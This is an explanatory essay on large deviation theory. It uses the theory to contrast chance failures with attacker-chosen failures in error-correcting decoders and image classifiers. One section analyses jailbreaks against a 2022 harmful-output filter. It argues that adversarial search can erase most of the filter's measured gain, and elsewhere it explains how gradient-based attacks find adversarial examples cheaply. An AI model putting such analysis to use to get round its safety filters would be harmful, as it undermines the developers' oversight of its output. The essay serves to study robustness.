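# Least-unlikely failures and adversarially chosen failures in AI systems

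## Rare failures by chance and rare failures by choice

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability that deals with rare events in systems of many random parts. It describes how fast the probability of such an event shrinks as the system grows, and what the event tends to look like when it occurs. Harald Cramér, a statistician who came to the subject through insurance claims, proved its first well-known theorem in 1938. Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan, and independently Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, developed it into a general theory in the 1960s and 1970s.

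Insurers also have a problem that this mathematics does not cover. Some house fires start with a shorted wire, and others are set by owners who want the insurance money. Insurers can use records of past fires to price the accidents fairly, but not the arson, because the arsonist has read the policy and chooses which house to burn and when.

AI systems fail in both ways. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it occasionally produces a harmful answer that nobody sought. Other harmful answers occur because someone searched for a *jailbreak*, an input that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to refuse.

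The *natural distribution* is the probability distribution of a system's inputs, noise or outputs in ordinary operation, when nobody is trying to cause failure. The *failure set* contains every input, noise pattern or output that counts as a failure. The *likeliest failure* is the most probable single member of this set. Physicists call it an instanton, and reliability engineers call it the most probable failure point. A *typical failure* is the kind one usually gets by sampling from the natural distribution and keeping only the failures, and it can look quite unlike the likeliest failure. A *selected failure* is one that an attacker or an optimizing process picks for its effect. Attackers work within an *attack budget*, a limit on what they can change or use, such as the size of a perturbation or the number of attempts.

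An event of probability $p$ has an improbability of $-\ln p$ *nats*, so one chance in a thousand is 6.9 nats and one in a million is 13.8. When independent events occur together, their probabilities multiply and their nats add. Much of the argument about attackers depends on that difference.

### The least improbable way to fail

Take a system with $N$ random parts and watch some average over them, say the fraction that fail. For a large class of such systems, the probability that the average $A_N$ comes out near a value $a$ has the form

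$$P(A_N \approx a) \approx e^{-N I(a)}.$$

This is the *large deviation principle*. The function $I$ is the *rate function*, the number of nats that each part adds to the improbability of $a$. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, define it as the limit of $-\frac{1}{N}\ln P$ as $N$ grows. It is zero at the value where the average settles and positive at values that become exponentially rare. The formula keeps only the exponential and drops slower factors, such as a square root of $N$, so the estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten in a system of modest size.

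A failure set usually contains many values of $a$. Its probability is then a sum of exponentials, and once $N$ is large the biggest term swamps the others:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \exp\Big(-N \min_{a\,\in\,\text{failure set}} I(a)\Big).$$

So, to exponential order, the probability of failing at all equals the probability of the most likely way to fail. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, describes the "least improbable" event that leads to a large deviation. The large parameter can be the number of parts, but it can also be the inverse of a noise variance. When weak noise of variance $\varepsilon$ pushes a particle over a ridge from one valley into the next, the probability scales as $e^{-I/\varepsilon}$, so halving the variance doubles the exponent.

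The principle can fail when extreme values of the individual parts are too common. Touchette gives the example of variables with power-law tails and finite variance, for which the rate function of the average is zero everywhere. Large deviations of the average still become less likely as $N$ grows, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Shared causes create a different problem, because they can keep an outcome from becoming rare as the sample grows. Burenev and colleagues take an average of Gaussian variables and add one coin toss that shifts the whole average to +1 or to −1. The rate function is then zero at both values, so neither becomes rare with further sampling. Similarly, if a hundred copies of one AI model share a blind spot, adding more copies doesn't make it rare for them to fail together, however carefully someone has measured the failure rate of each copy.

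### One hundred decisions

Suppose a system makes 100 independent decisions, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and the system as a whole fails when at least 50 of them do. For yes-or-no events the rate function is

$$I(s) = s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is 0.1 and $s$ is the fraction of decisions that fail. The expression is a *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In general $D(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over outcomes drawn from $Q$. In this case $Q$ is a coin that fails half the time and $P$ is a coin that fails one time in ten.

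At $s = 0.5$ the two terms are 0.805 and −0.294, which sum to 0.511 nats per decision. Over a hundred decisions that is 51 nats, so the probability is of order $e^{-51}$, about 7 in $10^{23}$. Sixty failures would carry 75 nats, so the minimum is at the edge of the failure set, at exactly fifty failures. The full binomial sum is about 6 in $10^{24}$. The estimate is therefore about eleven times too high, but the difference in nats is small, 51.1 against a true value of 53.5. Patterns with exactly fifty failures supply 89 percent of the full sum, so the largest term already dominates.

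Any one pattern in which fifty named decisions fail and the other fifty hold has probability $0.1^{50} \times 0.9^{50}$, an improbability of 120.4 nats. About $10^{29}$ such patterns exist, and the natural logarithm of their number is 66.8. Multiplying the probability of one pattern by the number of patterns subtracts 66.8 from 120.4, so exactly fifty failures in any arrangement have an improbability of 53.6 nats. Fifty failures are therefore about 67 nats less improbable for someone who doesn't care which decisions fail than for someone who needs fifty particular ones to fail.

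If the system makes 200 decisions and the threshold is still half of them, the exponent doubles to 102 nats and the estimated probability drops to about 4 in $10^{45}$. An attacker who controls the outcomes then needs 100 failures instead of 50.

### What the failures look like

If the one-in-$10^{23}$ event did happen, an investigator going through the hundred decisions would find that they had behaved like fair coins. That is the content of the *Gibbs conditioning principle*. Given that a rare average has occurred, any small group of the parts looks like independent draws from a *tilted distribution*, the natural distribution reweighted by the exponential of a score so that high-scoring cases become more common:

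$$P_k(x) = \frac{e^{k f(x)}\,P(x)}{E[e^{k f(X)}]}.$$

Let the score $f$ be 1 for a failed decision and 0 for a sound one, and set $k = \ln 9$. The weight of failure then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the weight of success stays at 0.9. After rescaling, each has probability one half, even though no single decision has to be unusual.

*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) makes this idea precise for constraints such as "the average is at least $\alpha$". Conditional on the constraint, the distribution of a single part converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the natural distribution, among all those that satisfy the constraint. For a constraint on the average, this is the tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of some forms of reward training.

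In *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, Cator and Ferrari (2025) credit Vasicek with proving the result for one variable under particular constraints, Csiszár with extending it to several variables at once, and Dembo and Zeitouni with later naming it. Cator and Ferrari's own theorem allows the parts to differ from one another if each distribution meets a shape condition, which every yes-or-no decision satisfies, and the whole sequence meets a technical condition.

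When decisions differ in their chance of failing, the most likely failure can look very different from a typical one. Suppose fifty of the decisions are weak, failing with probability 0.12, and fifty are strong, failing with probability 0.08, so the average is still 0.1. The single most likely failure is now the one in which every weak decision fails and every strong one holds, because moving any failure from a weak decision to a strong one lowers the probability. Tilting multiplies every decision's odds of failure by the same factor, about 9.2, which raises the failure probability to 0.56 for weak decisions and 0.44 for strong ones. A typical failure therefore involves about 28 weak decisions and 22 strong ones. Fewer than one failure in $10^{24}$ matches the most likely pattern, so an engineer who guarded against only that pattern would prevent almost no failures, although finding it does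 show which decisions are weak.

The same gap exists in ordinary operation. When each of the hundred decisions has a 0.1 probability of failure, the single most probable outcome is no failures, but it occurs only once in about 38,000 runs, and a typical run has around ten failures. For images under random noise, the gap between the nearest failure and the typical one is geometric.

Tilting applies only when the parts share the excess. Cator and Ferrari describe an exception, *condensation*, which can occur when large values of a single part are not exponentially rare. One part may then absorb the entire excess while the rest behave normally. For example, an insurer might fail because every town had somewhat more fires than normal, which fits a tilted distribution, or because of one very large claim, which is condensation. Looking for slightly elevated losses everywhere would give no warning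 of the second kind of failure.

Tilting is also useful for estimating the probability of rare failures. Simulating the hundred decisions directly would take about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ runs per failure. *Importance sampling* means sampling from a distribution where failures are common and then reweighting to recover their natural probability. Here one would simulate each decision as a fair coin toss, so that slightly more than half of all runs fail, and give each failed run with $m$ failed decisions the weight $0.2^m \times 1.8^{100-m}$. Runs that do not fail get weight zero. The average weight over all runs estimates the true probability, and a few thousand runs give a decent estimate.

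### The exponential and the straight line

In *Adversarial attacks and optimal control*, a blog post of 22 May 2022, Jan Hendrik Kirchner applied this mathematics to attackers. His running example was Zillow, an American property website that lost 420 million dollars buying houses to renovate and resell. If each deal independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

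For less extreme disasters, Kirchner set up a control problem in which the controller must bring about the disaster but can choose how, and tries to minimize the average *excess surprise*. The surprise of a sequence is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Its excess surprise is its surprise under the natural law minus its surprise under a law that makes such sequences typical. In the hundred-decision example, this is 120 − 69 = 51 nats. The minimum per deal, which Kirchner writes as $J$, is again the KL divergence and hence the rate function.

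The post's main point is to compare the probability that the disaster happens by chance, which is about $e^{-NJ}$, with the surprise that somebody must supply to cause it, which is $NJ$. Doubling the number of deals squares the already tiny probability but only doubles the surprise a hostile seller must supply. Sellers know things about their own houses that an automatic estimate misses, so making more deals may just give them more opportunities to exploit this.

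One reader disputed the history, saying that Zillow's managers knew they would mostly win the houses their pricing model overvalued, and bought them anyway to meet growth targets. Kirchner added a note to the post acknowledging the correction, but the argument does not depend on the anecdote.

Kirchner also applied the conversion to AI, using a filter against harmful output that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had reported on earlier that month. In the figures Kirchner quotes, the filter reduced harmful output from 2.5 percent to 0.003 percent, and adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs that fooled it, reduced it further to 0.002 percent. Overall, the failure rate fell by a factor of 1,250. The relevant measure for an attacker is surprise, which only tripled, from 3.6 nats (closer to 3.7) to 10.8. Adversarial training accounted for 0.4 nats of that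 increase.

Kirchner saw a match with another of Redwood's findings, that tool-assisted search for adversarial examples was a thousand times more effective than naive sampling. A factor of a thousand is about 6.9 nats. If it applied in full to the finished filter, which the post does not establish, it would cancel nearly all of the filter's improvement. These results date from 2022 and don't show how strong present filters are.

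### What the attacker pays

Part of this is simply a theorem. Kirchner describes $NJ$ as a lower bound on the surprise that a catastrophe requires, and an exact version of the bound takes two lines. Let an attacker replace the natural distribution $P$ with some $Q$ under which failure is certain. Write $F$ for the failure set and $P_F$ for the natural distribution conditioned on failure, so that $P_F(x) = P(x)/P(F)$ inside $F$. Then $\ln(Q/P) = \ln(Q/P_F) - \ln P(F)$, and averaging over $Q$ gives

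$$D(Q\|P) = D(Q\|P_F) - \ln P(F).$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so making failure certain requires moving the distribution by at least as many nats as the failure's natural improbability. The shift equals this minimum only if the failures have the same distribution as those that occur by chance. In the hundred-decision example, the minimum is 53.5 nats, but an attacker who insists on one particular pattern of fifty must move the distribution by 120 nats.

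But an attacker's resources are not ordinarily measured in nats. A reader of the post asked what the surprise "required" to bring something about meant, then suggested a way to measure it, in which a controller who can draw $k$ outcomes at random and keep the best one gets about $\ln k$ nats. Kirchner agreed. An event of probability $p$ turns up about once in $1/p$ draws, so $k$ draws are enough to find events of probability around $1/k$.

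The number of random draws needed to reach an outcome grows exponentially with the nats of selection. Reaching 51 nats this way takes $e^{51}$ draws, and doubling the nats squares the number of draws. An attacker who can only draw outcomes and look at them needs as many tries as it would take for the failure to occur by chance. The attacker's one advantage is being able to make those tries quickly on a private copy of the system. Nats measure how small a part of the possible outcomes has been selected, not the effort it took to select it.

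If the same attacker gets feedback on each decision separately and can redo any decision until it fails, each failure takes ten tries on average, so fifty failures take about 500 tries.

| | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures needed | 50 | 100 |
| Exact natural improbability | 53.5 nats | 104.9 nats |
| Expected tries, redrawing the whole run each time | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{45}$ |
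| Expected tries, redrawing one decision at a time | 500 | 1,000 |

With separate feedback, the line is straight again. The attacker achieves about as much selection as before, but can now see partial progress and keep it.

The gradient of a neural network's output with respect to its inputs shows which way to push thousands of numbers at once, and computing it takes roughly as much compute as a few runs of the model. Following the gradient may therefore make finding a failure many nats more likely than it would be by chance, with little compute. It may also add very few nats, if the gradient is close to zero or leads somewhere useless, and the rate function doesn't determine which will happen.

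Kirchner tried to turn nats into actions by imagining an AI at a control panel for the universe and counting the operations it needs to cause the catastrophe. Kirchner conceded that the count is still not well defined, because there is no privileged way to design the panel. Real attacks do go through a panel of some kind, and its design determines how hard they are. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, also treats the attack as a control problem, with an objective that reflects the adversary's goals of doing harm and being hard to detect. Avoiding detection comes closest to a limit measured in nats, because a defender can flag whatever would be improbable in ordinary traffic. A cap on how far an image may change is a limit on distance. A commercial chatbot charges by the amount of text, whether or not that text is probable.

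The question for any particular system, then, is whether the effort an attacker needs to cause a failure equals the failure's improbability by chance. If so, the easiest failure to cause is also the most likely to occur by chance, and a single search can find both. Otherwise, a system can contain a failure that would take $10^{23}$ tries to reach by chance but only 500 for an attacker.

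## An error-correcting decoder and the noise most likely to defeat it

Researchers have explicitly computed the most likely failure of error-correcting decoders, called the instanton, so we can check whether an attacker would choose the same one. An *error-correcting code* adds redundant bits to a message to make a longer *codeword*. A decoder uses the redundancy to recover the message after noise has damaged the codeword on a radio link or a hard disk. The decoder fails if it returns anything other than the codeword the sender transmitted.

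*Low-density parity-check* (LDPC) codes, which Wi-Fi and 5G use, define their codewords through *checks*. Each check covers a handful of bits and requires an even number of them to be ones. An ideal decoder would compare the received signal with every codeword and pick the most likely one, but even a code for 64-bit messages has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ codewords.

Practical decoders are iterative. Each bit starts with a number from the received signal. The number's sign indicates 0 or 1, and its size reflects how clear the signal was. For each bit in its group, a check computes which value would make the group even, given the other bits, and sends the bit a message only as strong as the weakest of the other bits' numbers. Each bit adds these messages to its own number, and the exchange repeats. The method is fast, and it would be exact if the network of bits and checks had no loops. Real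 codes have loops, so a bit's influence can return to it and be treated as new evidence.

As the noise weakens, the error rate of a good LDPC code falls steeply at first, then flattens into an *error floor*, where further reductions in noise help much less. *Diagnosis of weaknesses in modern error correction codes* (Stepanov, Chernyak and colleagues, 2005) gave typical required error rates of $10^{-12}$ for optical links, $10^{-15}$ for hard drives and $10^{-20}$ for storage in banks. Direct simulation could not then measure rates below about $10^{-9}$, because it produced too few errors to count. Hardware has since improved, and an emulator described in *Diversity Methods for Improving Convergence and Accuracy of Quantum Error Correction Decoders* (2025) ran more than $10^{13}$ samples in 20 days. At that speed, a failure that occurs once in $10^{20}$ samples would still take about half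 a million years to appear.

### From an error rate to a distance

Stepanov and colleagues replaced the simulation with a minimization. Suppose the sender transmits the value +1 for every bit, which loses no generality because the code and channel are symmetric. The channel subtracts a noise vector $\xi$, with one component per bit. Under Gaussian noise its probability density is proportional to

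$$e^{-s^2 |\xi|^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the signal's amplitude divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The error rate is the integral of this density over all the noise vectors that make decoding fail.

When $s$ is large, the integral is dominated by the part of the failure set where the noise density is highest, as in any large deviation estimate. The density depends only on the length of $\xi$ and decreases with it, so the most likely failure is the shortest noise vector that reaches the *error surface*, the boundary between noise that the decoder corrects and noise that it doesn't. If that vector has squared length $l^2$, the error rate is roughly $e^{-l^2 s^2/2}$.

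To find the noise most likely to defeat the decoder, the team picked a direction in noise space and used bisection to locate the length at which decoding begins to fail. They then adjusted the direction to shorten that length, using an optimization routine nicknamed "amoeba" that needs no gradients. The error surface has many local minima, so they repeated the search from many random starting points.

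Their test case was a code of 155 bits and 93 checks, with three checks on each bit and five bits in each check. Its closest codewords differ in 20 bits. To confuse an ideal decoder, noise must move the signal halfway from one codeword to another, which means shifting each of 20 bits by 1, for a squared length of 20. For an iterative decoder that stops after four rounds, the shortest noise vector they found that causes a failure had a squared length of $46^2/210$, or about 10.08, with all of its noise on 12 bits. Two others had squared lengths of 10.20 and 10.30.

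The odd fraction has an explanation. Unroll the four rounds of decoding into a tree, starting from the bit in error. Each bit has three checks and each check passes on only its weakest input, so $1+3+6+12+24 = 46$ positions in the tree contribute to the final decision. Because of loops, several positions are copies of the same bit. If bit $i$ contributes $n_i$ times, the decision is balanced when $\sum_i n_i(1-\xi_i) = 0$, and the shortest noise vector that satisfies this has squared length

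$$l^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}.$$

This value would be 46 if the 46 positions were all different bits. In the shortest failure, they are copies of only 12 bits, repeated unevenly, which lowers the value to 10.08.

Flipping all 46 positions satisfies every check on the tree, but flipping the corresponding 12 bits cannot give another codeword of the real code, because its codewords differ in at least 20 places. A pattern that satisfies every check on the tree without matching a real codeword is called a *pseudo-codeword*, and the most likely failure lies halfway between it and the true codeword.

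When $s = 2$, the noise has a standard deviation of half the signal's amplitude. The estimate is $e^{-20.15}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$, for the iterative decoder and $e^{-40}$, about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, for the ideal decoder. These figures omit slower-varying factors and the number of equivalent failures, but they differ by a factor of about 400 million. At this noise level, the second and third failures have 78 and 64 percent of the density of the first, so an accurate estimate has to include them.

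A typical failure looks different from all three. Ordinary noise at $s=2$ has a squared length of about $155/4$, or 39, nearly four times that of the likeliest failure. The decoder almost always corrects it because it points in a harmless direction. In *The error-floor of LDPC codes in the Laplacian channel*, Stepanov and Chertkov inferred from simulations how the area of the error surface grows with distance. Their formula implies that failing noise at $s=2$ has an average squared length of about 49, the sum of 10 for the likeliest failure and 39 for ordinary noise. So a typical failure contains the dangerous push, but it is hidden by noise on all 155 bits.

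### A jammer with limited power

Suppose that a jammer adds the noise deliberately and has limited energy for each codeword. Energy is the sum of the squared noise values, so the successful attack that needs the least energy is the shortest vector that reaches the error surface. Stepanov and colleagues solved this minimization problem. The 155 transmitted values have a total energy of 155, and the jammer needs just over 10.08, or 6.5 percent of that total. Ordinary noise at $s=2$ has almost four times as much energy as the jammer needs, but it causes an error only about once in half a billion transmissions.

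A failure's natural improbability is $s^2/2$ times its energy, so ranking failures by improbability gives the same order as ranking them by the energy the jammer needs. The most likely failure here is therefore also the one the jammer selects. Accident and attack still differ in the way Kirchner described. Halving the variance of the natural noise squares the chance of an accidental error, reducing it from $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ to about $3 \times 10^{-18}$, but the jammer still needs an energy of 10.08.

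The jammer must also know which codeword is being sent, because the push has to oppose the transmitted value of each bit. A jammer who knew the 12 positions but had to guess the signs might have as little as one chance in 4,096 of getting them all right. *Quadratically Constrained Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2018) summarizes results on how much this knowledge matters for the best possible codes, given signal power $P$ and jamming power $N$. If the jammer doesn't know the codeword and $P$ exceeds $N$, reliable communication is possible at up to $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+P/N)$ bits per transmitted value, the same as under Gaussian noise of equal power. If the jammer sees the codeword first, the achievable rate drops to zero once $N$ reaches half of $P$.

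Even a fully informed jammer may not want the failure that takes the least noise. A pseudo-codeword usually violates some of the real checks, so the receiver can detect it and request the message again. Planting a false message that passes every check can take more noise. This can be proved for *linear programming* (LP) decoding, which lets bits take fractional values and minimizes a linear objective subject to relaxed versions of the checks. Whenever an LP decoder returns a true codeword, it is the one an ideal decoder would have chosen, so a forger needs enough noise to mislead the ideal decoder too. For the 155-bit code, Chertkov and Stepanov's *Searching for low weight pseudo-codewords* found LP failures starting at a squared length of about 16.4, while a forger would need at least 20.

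### Changing the noise

On some channels the receiver gets only zeros and ones, and noise flips each bit independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Each additional flip makes a noise pattern less probable by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 99, or 4.6 nats, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The most likely failure is therefore the pattern that causes a decoding error with the fewest flips. Noise can no longer cause an error by shifting many bits slightly.

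An ideal decoder for the 155-bit code corrects any nine flips. Chilappagari, Chertkov and Vasic (2008) showed in *Provably efficient instanton search algorithm for LP decoding of LDPC codes* that the LP decoder can fail after five. They found 155 such patterns and proved that no smaller one exists. Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues (2009) reported in *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* that a simpler decoder, Gallager A, can fail after three flips. They also compared the LP decoder's failures under bit flips and under Gaussian noise. Both involve the same clusters of five bits, but the pseudo-codewords behind the five-flip failures are not the closest ones under Gaussian noise. The most likely failure therefore changes with the noise, even with the same code and decoder.

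An attacker who can flip any bit but must use as few flips as possible would again choose the most likely failure. If some bits are easier to reach than others, the attacker may prefer six easy flips to five hard ones.

If the noise distribution changes but the jammer's power limit stays the same, the likeliest failure can differ from the one a jammer would choose. Stepanov and Chertkov ran the same 155-bit code and four-round decoder under Laplacian noise, whose density falls as $e^{-s\sum_i|\xi_i|}$, which makes large values on single bits much more likely than they are under Gaussian noise. The likeliest failure they found has noise on only four bits, two of them pushed from +1 to −1. The decoder fails on both this pattern and the 12-bit one, so their probabilities can be compared under either distribution.

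| | Sum of squares (Gaussian cost, jammer's energy) | Sum of absolute values (Laplacian cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 12-bit pattern | 10.08 | 10.08 |
| 4-bit pattern | about 14.5 | 7.6 |

If the natural noise is Laplacian, the four-bit pattern is the most likely failure, but a jammer with limited energy would still use the 12-bit one. At $s = 5$, the 12-bit pattern's density under the natural noise is about 240,000 times lower than the four-bit pattern's. So the noise distribution determines which failure is most likely, and an attacker chooses the same failure only if the failures that use less of the attacker's limited resource are also more likely. The same issue arises with the smallest perturbations of images, where the attacker is usually limited by distance from the original image.

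### Faster searches and better codes

The amoeba search was general but slow. Chertkov and Stepanov sped it up for LP decoders by using the decoder's mistakes. Their method starts with noise strong enough to cause a failure and decodes it into a pseudo-codeword. It then moves to the nearest noise vector balanced between the true codeword and that pseudo-codeword, and decodes again. In their experiments, the distance never increased between steps. For channels that flip bits, Chilappagari and colleagues proved that their version stops within twice as many steps as there were flips at the start. In one run, the number of flips fell from 12 random ones to nine, then six, then five.

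Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest failure from any one starting point. A *trapping set* is a group of bits on which iterative decoding gets stuck, and *Turán-Theoretic Bounds on Several Elementary Trapping Sets in LDPC Codes* (2026) notes that even approximating the size of the smallest one is NP-hard. The proof that five flips is the minimum for the 155-bit code came from a separate bound.

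Repeated searches also show how common the nearby failures are. In a 672-bit code that Chertkov and Stepanov examined, the nearest failure had a squared length of 16, but such failures were very rare compared with those from 27.3 upward. The simulated error rate mainly reflected the more distant failures at moderate noise, and moved toward the rate expected from the nearest failure only at weaker noise. A jammer could use the nearest failure at any noise level, so an engineer who extrapolated from the moderate-noise error rate would overestimate the energy needed for an attack.

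Engineers can use the failures they find to repair a code. Chilappagari and colleagues built another 155-bit code without the five-bit clusters, which raised the smallest LP failure from five flips to six. They didn't know how many six-flip failures the new code had, so they plotted its error rate for assumed counts between 200 and 5,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, accidental failures would be roughly 30 to 800 times rarer under those assumptions, but an attacker would need only one more flip to cause a failure.

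Another option is to keep the code and change the decoder. Chertkov (2007), in *Reducing the Error Floor*, reran failed decodings with a single bit fixed at 0 or 1, which corrected all of the roughly 200 dangerous pseudo-codewords that earlier searches had found in the 155-bit code. *Boosting Learning for LDPC Codes to Improve the Error-Floor Performance* (2023) describes a two-stage neural decoder whose second stage is trained specifically on words that the first fails to correct.

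The same approach now helps with quantum computers, where each possible hardware fault has its own probability. Pacenti, Raveendran and Vasić listed 92 million small structures in one quantum code and tested every pattern of up to four faults on them (*Trapping Sets of Detector Error Models*, 2026). The resulting prediction closely matched the simulated error floor for one of three decoders and was within a factor of ten for the other two. All three decoders failed on some patterns of four faults, and one failed on patterns of three, although the code can in principle correct any five.

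## Image classifiers under random noise and under attack

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a label. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so each picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, and a poor camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of them. This noise defines the natural distribution around each picture, and the failure set contains every noise vector that turns a correct label into a wrong one.

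### The smallest attack and the most probable failure point

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to fool a classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the smallest such alteration of an image $x$ by

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x),$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the classifier's label and $\|r\|_2$ is the *L2 length* of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Under the camera's noise, a change $r$ has a probability density proportional to $e^{-\|r\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the shortest change that alters the label is also the most probable one, as it was for the decoder. An attacker with an L2 budget and an engineer looking for the likeliest failure have the same minimization problem to solve.

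Structural engineers approach this problem with the *first-order reliability method* (FORM), which *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) traces to Hasofer and Lind in 1974. The method rescales the uncertain quantities so that each is a standard Gaussian, then finds the failure nearest to the origin, called the most probable failure point. It replaces the boundary of the failure set with a flat one that touches it at that point, and computes the probability of landing beyond the flat boundary. For the noisy picture, rescaling means dividing the noise by $\sigma$, so the most probable failure point is the smallest L2 attack in units of $\sigma$.

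The nearest failure is also the most likely one because the noise is equally strong in every direction. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies the same mathematics to power grids, where some loads vary more than others and many vary together. There, the collapse nearest to normal operation in ordinary distance is generally not the most probable one. To find the most probable one, engineers have to measure each change relative to how much the loads usually vary in that direction. Similarly, if a camera's noise were stronger in dark areas, the nearest failure would generally not be the most likely one.

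### A flat boundary

If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, one number determines whether a noisy picture fails. Let $w$ be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, and let $d$ be the distance from the clean picture to the boundary. Noise $\xi$ causes a failure when its component along $w$ is at least $d$. That component is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the picture has. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ is

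$$\mu = P(w\cdot\xi \ge d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ from the clean picture. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 5.54 for 3,072 dimensions, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than an ordinary noisy copy.

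Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.43. The improbability of an accident is roughly $d^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, where $d$ is that distance, so the distance an attacker must cover grows as the square root of the improbability.

Distance is also a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker may change the picture by at most 0.25 in length and tries directions at random. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one direction in $10^{1300}$ points closely enough toward the boundary to succeed. But if the boundary is flat, one gradient computation gives the exact direction.

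### What a failing noisy picture looks like

Among noisy copies that fail in this example, the component along $w$ averages 0.27, just past the boundary at 0.23. Failure doesn't depend on the other 3,071 directions, so they still contain ordinary noise, with a total length of 5.54. As with the decoder, a typical failure therefore combines a component in the direction of the most likely failure with ordinary noise in every other direction. Its total length is about 5.55, almost the same as for noise that doesn't cause a failure, and the component along $w$ contributes only 0.2 percent of the squared length. To a person, the failing copy would look no different from the 99 copies in 100 that the classifier gets right.

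*Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) derives the same pattern for a wide class of systems. As the failure becomes rarer, variation along the critical direction shrinks, but variation perpendicular to it stays at its ordinary size.

Averaging many noisy copies of a picture that a classifier gets wrong should cancel the ordinary noise and leave the shift toward the error that the copies share. Ford and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 picture with $\sigma = 0.05$, where the classifier failed on about 1.7 percent of noisy copies. The failing copies were each at a distance of about 2.8 from the clean picture. Their average was only 0.33 away, and the classifier still got it wrong. The nearest error found by attack was at 0.12, close to the 0.106 expected from a flat boundary with the same failure rate.

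### Searching for the nearest failure

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so finding the nearest failure takes a search. DeepFool treats the classifier as flat around the current image, jumps to where the flat boundary would be, and repeats until the label changes. If $f$ is a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other, each jump is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

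For GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found changes that averaged 0.19 percent of the image's vector length. Each took about 0.8 seconds to compute.

DeepFool's search is greedy and may stop at a failure that isn't the nearest. A minimal change ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) showed that DeepFool's changes often meet neither condition, and added a step that turns the change toward the perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the median length of the change from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

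Finding a closer error matters more for estimating the chance of an accident than for attacking. An attacker may not care whether the image must change by 0.15 or 0.10, since both changes are tiny. But with a flat boundary and $\sigma = 0.05$, the error rate is 0.13 percent at a distance of 0.15 and 2.3 percent at 0.10. Any distance found by attack is an upper limit on the true distance to the nearest error, so an engineer who uses it to estimate the probability of the most likely failure will tend to underestimate that probability.

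Other searches can also settle on a less probable failure. Breitung's *Is it time to adjust the sails?* describes a problem with two variables and two failure regions, one at distance 5 and the other at distance 6. A popular method that approaches failure in stages settles on the farther region, although the nearer one is several hundred times more probable.

### Tests on real classifiers in 2019

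Ford and colleagues, then at Google Brain, tested how well the flat-boundary formula fits neural networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1 percent of noisy copies wrong. They then looked for the nearest error with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted distance. The formula predicts that the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times the noise level. Most images came close to this ratio on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whether the classifier had ordinary training or was trained on noisy images. A classifier with that error rate in noise would therefore have adversarial examples at these distances even if its boundary were flat.

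The team also published two individual cases:

| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image (a panda) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level $\sigma$ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copies given the wrong label studied | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") |
| Distance predicted for a flat boundary | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance found by a targeted attack | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The CIFAR-10 prediction of 0.081 doesn't match the printed error rate of 0.21 percent. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1 percent, so one of the printed figures probably has a misplaced decimal point. Either way, the predictions are right to within a factor of about two.

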